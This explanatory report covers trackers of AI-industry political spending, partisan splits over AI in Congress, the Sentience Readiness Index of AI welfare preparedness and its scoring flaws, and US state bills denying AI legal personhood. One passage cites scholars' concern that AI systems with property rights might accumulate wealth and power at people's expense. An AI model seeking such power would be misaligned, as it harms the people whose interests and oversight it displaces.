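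White's Tech Influence Watch covers crypto as well as AI. It has separate pages for battlegrounds and safe seats, and it shows how each candidate fared (White, *Election results*). It also lists donations that AI companies and executives made directly to campaigns, which a count of super PAC spending would miss. The tracker's AI page, from White's newsletter Citation Needed, lists $146,751 for Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican who lost, and $108,887 for Speaker Johnson, who won a safe seat.

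Different trackers' totals for political spending aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Shortly before the New York primary, OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles campaign finance data, counted $43.3 million that AI super PACs had already spent on congressional races. The AI Vote Guide put the industry's investment in the midterms at about $185 million, based on what donors had put into the networks. White's total of $250 million covered both AI and crypto and included the months up to November.

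None of the trackers can identify donors to a nonprofit that keeps their names secret. A super PAC must report its donors, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4) organisation such as Public First Action, the filing lists only that organisation's name. The public can therefore find out more about who funds Leading the Future than about who funds its opponents, even though those opponents campaign for transparency from AI companies.

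### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Mathur's sorting is the strongest evidence that the parties are dividing. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that much of the earlier cooperation had "ground to a halt" in the three years since he arrived in Congress, and partly blamed the president's hands-off approach. In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats produced 85 recommendations on AI.

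The scores depend heavily on the question, however. Newsweek's averages for the two parties are 1.67 points apart on data centres but only 0.5 apart on national security, where Democrats average 3.9 and Republicans 4.4. Roe found no visible party split over whether members took AGI seriously, though the members most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats. On OpenPolicyAI, Democrats and the independents allied with them average 75 and Republicans 67, but so many of the site's scores are identical that they would hide a real division between the parties.

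Republicans are also divided. A Washington Post analysis of politicians' newsletters and social media posts about data centres, summarised by FlowingData, found that Democrats were negative throughout and became more so, while Republicans stressed the benefits until early 2026, when their messages turned negative too. By the summer, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), activists with ties to the Tea Party movement were protesting against data centres and urging Republicans to stop ignoring the issue. The GUARD Act has eight Democratic and four Republican cosponsors, and the meeting that Min's office reported also included members of both parties.

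Some Democrats asked Mathur to move them out of the "critical" group, which suggests that the division isn't settled among Democrats. Almost nobody asked to be moved into it. Mathur thinks fundraising may be one reason, since AI companies and investors were spending heavily on the elections, and some Democrats also worry about falling behind China. The Democrats who asked to be moved might accept the label more readily now that their party has won an election in which many of its candidates attacked AI companies.

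The modest gap between the parties in LCV's first scores later became an almost complete split, so early gaps can be a poor guide to later ones. The same could happen with AI, or the parties could divide over data centres and still agree about chatbots for children. Safety groups' own grades may affect the outcome. If nearly all the As go to Democrats, Republican members and donors may conclude that AI safety is a Democratic cause, as Roe already feared in January. Public First Action's separate Republican super PAC may help to prevent that, though it means backing members such as Ricketts, whose main concern is China.

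From 3 January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers and decide which AI bills get a vote, so graders may finally have contested roll calls to use. They could then check the statement-based grades against votes. If members with an A from Amram vote for safety bills more often than members of the same party with a C, the grades will have measured more than party and public statements.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) begins a list that will allow a similar check. It records the investigations into technology companies that lawmakers have promised, with the date, a direct quote and a link for each, but gives no grades. On 23 November, for example, Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chip company Nvidia. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to see whether it took place.

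## Scorecards, indexes and bills on AI welfare and AI legal status

AI safety groups grade politicians on whether they would protect people from AI. AI welfare groups worry that some AI systems may have interests of their own, now or in the future. The few ratings they have published compare governments rather than politicians. Legislators have taken few votes on the subject, and the best-known were on bills to deny AI systems legal status.

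The ratings and the bills often mix sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or suffering, with legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties in law. Corporations have legal personhood although they feel nothing, so a state can deny AI systems personhood without deciding whether they feel anything.

### SAPAN and the Sentience Readiness Index

Tony Rost, an executive at a technology services firm, founded the Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network (SAPAN) around the start of 2024. Rost says its Artificial Welfare Index compared 30 governments on recognition, governance and legal frameworks. SAPAN also wrote model legislation when most people thought such work premature. No legislator appears to have introduced it.

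SAPAN later split its work between a charity called the Harder Problem Project, which does the educational work, and a separate Action Fund, which does the advocacy, according to Rost's funding appeal on Manifund, *Prebunking AI Consciousness Before the Frames Harden*. Rost ran the charity part-time and unpaid, and sought $48,600 for six months of work.

The charity's main rating is the Sentience Readiness Index, which covers 30 countries and the European Union. The index scores each government from 0 to 100 on how well prepared its society would be if credible claims of AI sentience arose. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, describes the latest edition, which reflects conditions in December 2025. The United Kingdom scored highest, with 49, followed by the European Union (46.75) and the United States (45.25). Russia (16.30) and Turkey (14.25) scored lowest, and the average was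 33.

Language models scored each government against a written rubric, and reviewers then revised the results over several rounds, with advice from the charity's board of scientists. The final score is a weighted average of six categories. The table shows this calculation for the United States and for Mexico, which has the highest score on policy.

| Category | Weight | US score | US points | Mexico score | Mexico points |
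|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy environment | 20% | 35 | 7.00 | 62 | 12.40 |
| Institutional engagement | 15% | 45 | 6.75 | 13 | 1.95 |
| Research environment | 15% | 75 | 11.25 | 55 | 8.25 |
| Professional readiness | 20% | 25 | 5.00 | 15 | 3.00 |
| Public discourse | 15% | 40 | 6.00 | 23 | 3.45 |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% | 50 | 7.50 | 42 | 6.30 |
| Total | 100% | | 43.50 | | 35.35 |
| Published score | | | 45.25 | | 35.50 |

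The weighted average of the American category scores is 1.75 points lower than the published score. Rost attributes such gaps to rounding the category scores to whole numbers, but rounding can't move a weighted average by more than half a point. Sweden's published score is 3.25 points higher than the weighted average of its category scores, enough to change its rank by several places.

The scores also vary from one run to the next. For governments with at least three runs, the standard deviation averaged 4.4 points. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Against the other governments' published scores, its best run would have put it first and its worst 19th, its published rank. Rost therefore advises readers to trust the broad tiers more than the exact ranks.

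### What a low score means when there is almost no law

Rost attributes Mexico's policy score of 62 to several general AI bills since 2020 and a proposed constitutional amendment that would let Congress regulate AI, not to laws about sentient AI. With an average policy score, Mexico would drop from 15th to 19th. The index counts general legislative activity on AI because governments have done so little about sentience itself.

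The index mostly tracks wealth and political openness. Democracies averaged 36 and other regimes 22, and high-income countries scored about 13 points more than upper-middle-income ones. A single statistical factor explains 71 percent of the variation across the six categories. Rost still argues that the index measures something new, because some governments rank very differently on it than on general AI rankings. The main example is the Netherlands, which ranks seventh on the Oxford Insights index of government AI readiness and 19th here, but its score is also the least stable.

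One part of the policy category, "Foreclosure Status", appears to measure whether a government has already ruled out recognising AI systems. It is worth 5 points of the final score, a quarter of the category. If Congress permanently barred AI personhood and the United States lost all 5 points, its score would fall to 40.25. It would rank eighth and stay in the "Partially Prepared" tier.

Training could make up the loss. The professional readiness category covers how well doctors, lawyers, journalists and technology workers are prepared, and raising it from 25 to 50 also adds 5 points. Rost acknowledges that a strong category can hide a weak one. The Harder Problem Project writes guides for journalists, clinicians and teachers, so a government could raise its score partly by using the kind of material the charity produces.

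Established research groups don't publish ratings of this kind. Eleos AI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind study whether AI systems might have welfare. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the field, describes research fellowships, workshops and a map of stakeholders by the Partnership for Research into Sentient Machines. None of these groups seems to have explained why it doesn't grade governments. Rost describes a division of labour in which the research groups do the science and the charity prepares society. Another reason may be that researchers who can't say whether any system is sentient have little basis for judging a government's response.

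### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

In May 2026 Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander published a survey of US "exclusion bills", their term for bills that bar legal personhood for AI systems, declare them non-conscious, or do both. Their summary, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, reports that legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022 and that four states have enacted one.

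| State | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No personhood for AI, animals, nature or objects | Law since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | No legal personhood for AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | No legal personhood for AI, animals, land, weather or plants | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" in state law excludes AI, software, hardware and machines | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No legal personhood for AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 but not the Senate |
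| Ohio | AI is non-sentient and can't be a person, spouse, owner or company officer | In a House committee |
| Missouri | Much the same as Ohio | Not enacted |
| Wisconsin | No marriage or other legal rights for AI, which is not conscious | Not enacted |

All four laws deal with personhood, and no state has enacted a declaration that AI can't be conscious. Tennessee's bill came closest, because its first version also excluded AI from the legal meaning of "life", according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The enacted text, as FastDemocracy summarises it, covers only the word "person".

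The first law had little to do with AI. Its sponsor, Idaho Republican Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from winning legal rights for animals and natural resources, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. The governor signed it in March 2022 (LegiScan, *ID H0720*, 2022), eight months before ChatGPT came out.

The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group that rates bills and scores the state's legislators on their votes, gave Idaho's bill +1, so a vote for the ban raised a legislator's score. Miller (2022), in *House Bill 720*, justified the rating with lawsuits over chimpanzees and elephants and a court order about the offspring of Pablo Escobar's hippos. AI came up only in the text of the bill and in a remark about the right to own technology, so the +1 was not a judgment on AI.

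Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's law, had AI in mind. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) quotes Christensen on how fast the technology had expanded, and Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces the law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. In Oklahoma, Representative Maynard argued that rights come from the Creator and that people must never elevate machines to their own status, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026). Maynard's bill stalled in April, according to Legilist's *HB 3546*. In HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), Maynard said some of the ideas may return.

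### Who wrote the bills

The bills fall into two groups by wording. The first includes bills considered in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri that share a list of 11 kinds of non-person, from AI to weather and astronomical objects, and copy their definitions from Utah's law (Rost, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). The second includes the Missouri and Ohio bills that declare AI non-sentient.

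Ohio's bill is probably adapted from Missouri's or from an earlier draft that both used. Missouri's came first, in the 2025 session. Under both bills, labelling a system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" doesn't excuse its owner from liability. "Value locked" is rare enough that two drafters are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

The texts differ on when a court may hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's AI. The Missouri House of Representatives' official summary of the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* lists three situations in which a court may do so, such as when a company deliberately leaves the subsidiary without enough money to pay damages. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* lists the same three, but the parent isn't liable unless the person suing proves one of them. A program that searches for shared text would report a close match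 without showing that Ohio's version protects parent companies more.

Smith, Caviola and Alexander found ample evidence of coordination between states, but neither their summary nor Rost's article identifies a drafter. The drafter could be an advocacy group, a legislator whose bill others copied, or both.

### A liability rule or a denial of rights

Ohio's bill shows how a welfare index could misrepresent a law. Of the bill's 12 sections, one defines terms, four deal with what AI systems can't be or own, and seven concern liability and safety. Those seven include requirements that owners supervise risky systems and report serious injuries to the authorities.

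One of those seven voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable. Its purpose is to stop companies from blaming their software in court, though someone grading states on AI welfare could count it as another denial of legal status. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI, praised the bill for closing a "dangerous loophole", according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The trade association TechNet opposed it as a threat to developers. An AI safety group could therefore give the bill's sponsor an A while an AI welfare group gave the sponsor an F, both based on the bill's text.

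The liability rule could also leave victims worse off. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a critical analysis of the bill, describes a hypothetical AI system that controls several million dollars in Bitcoin after its maker has died. If the system harmed someone, a court couldn't order it to pay, because the bill would bar the court from treating it as able to own money or be liable. Such a case is far-fetched today, but the bill has no end date, so it would still apply if the case became plausible.

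State scores would have a further problem. No AI system has legal rights under current American law, as Alexander and Caviola (2026) point out in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. The main difference between an AI system in Idaho and one in a state that has never considered the question is therefore that Idaho's judges can't recognise AI personhood later. An index that put Idaho below the 38 states without an exclusion bill would be comparing what their courts might do one day, not how anyone there treats AI.

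### Do country rankings change governments?

The best evidence that ranking governments can change their laws comes from the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries (190 in its last editions) on how easily a company could do things like register, get a building permit or enforce a contract. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found in *The Power of Ranking* that governments responded to public ranking by choosing reforms that would raise their position. In an experiment, a country's rank affected how professional investors saw its prospects.

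India made improving its rank a national goal and rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Within India, the index covered only Mumbai and Delhi, so reforms there could raise the country's score without helping businesses elsewhere.

The influence of the World Bank's Doing Business index also gave governments a reason to press for better scores. The bank paused the index in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. It ended the index in 2021, after investigators it had hired concluded that senior officials had pushed staff to improve China's position. One of those officials disputed the findings.

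A finance minister might fear that a poor Doing Business rank would drive away investors, but Turkey loses no investment by coming last on the Sentience Readiness Index, so governments are also less likely to put pressure on its scorers. If governments did start to care about the index, they could easily dispute its scores, which move several points between runs.

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) makes a stronger claim for another AI governance index, that transparency itself drives progress. It cites the much higher scores of countries with public data on their AI rules. But an index that relies on public information will tend to score those countries higher whether or not transparency improves anything.

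Animal-protection rankings are closer in subject. The charity World Animal Protection graded 50 countries from A to G on their animal welfare laws and policies. No country got an A, according to the charity's *Animal welfare matters*. Sweden, the United Kingdom and Austria did best, while Morocco, Iran, Algeria and Belarus lacked even a basic legal framework. The *Animal Protection Index (API)* gives the United Kingdom a B, India a C, the United States a D and China an E.

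These animal welfare grades are more informative than the AI scores because most of the countries have animal welfare laws to compare. The criteria also include whether a country formally recognises animal sentience, which a legislature can do in a single statute. The United Kingdom did so in 2022 and set up a committee to advise on how policy affects sentient animals. It was already among the best-rated countries in 2020, so a poor grade can't have prompted the change. The grades give no evidence that the lowest-rated countries have responded.

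### Does early grading provoke bans?

Opponents of legal personhood for animals and nature turned to legislation after campaigners began to win. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, a Republican legislator introduced a bill to outlaw such rights, including any for AI. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* calls this kind of backlash "virtually inevitable" as campaigns for nonhuman rights continue. AI welfare groups could provoke the same reaction.

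There is little evidence so far that AI welfare indexes have prompted bills to exclude AI from legal personhood. Idaho and North Dakota acted before SAPAN existed. The survey of exclusion bills traces them to religious belief, worries about liability and child safety, and opposition to the rights-of-nature movement, and does not mention welfare indexes. Few legislators are likely to have heard of an index run by a part-time volunteer. A model bill that asked a state to recognise AI interests would be a much clearer target for opponents, especially if a city or a court adopted the idea.

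Rost argues for acting early because institutions take time to build and laws passed now will outlast today's AI systems. In a survey that Rost cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of AI systems having subjective experience by 2034 was 25 to 30 percent. Rost also compares the bans to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the Centers for Disease Control from using money to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but its funding fell by 96 percent. The comparison is loose, as Rost partly concedes, because the state bills don't restrict research money.

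Supporters of the bans can also argue for acting before the first case reaches a court. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, Ehrett (2026) warns that because law develops by analogy, courts could reason from corporate rights to rights for AI systems.

Alexander and Caviola think the bans are premature, but they accept that legal personhood could be dangerous. They write that AI systems with property rights might accumulate wealth and power at people's expense, and that a company could create huge numbers of digital "persons" with votes. But they also cite scholars who think an AI agent with assets to lose might have a reason to obey the law. They suggest narrower bans, for example on AI voting or AI marriage, until researchers know more.

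The disagreement about timing matters less if the law is easy to revisit. Rost proposes that Oklahoma's ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies could trigger a review. Either would keep companies from blaming their software in the meantime. Legislators would also have to debate the question again, which would put it on the record more directly than an index does.

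Such a clause gets into a bill only if someone asks for it. An Ohio House committee held three hearings on the state's bill in late 2025. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* lists the sponsor and five other witnesses, including the Alliance for Secure AI, TechNet and Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom, but no AI welfare group.
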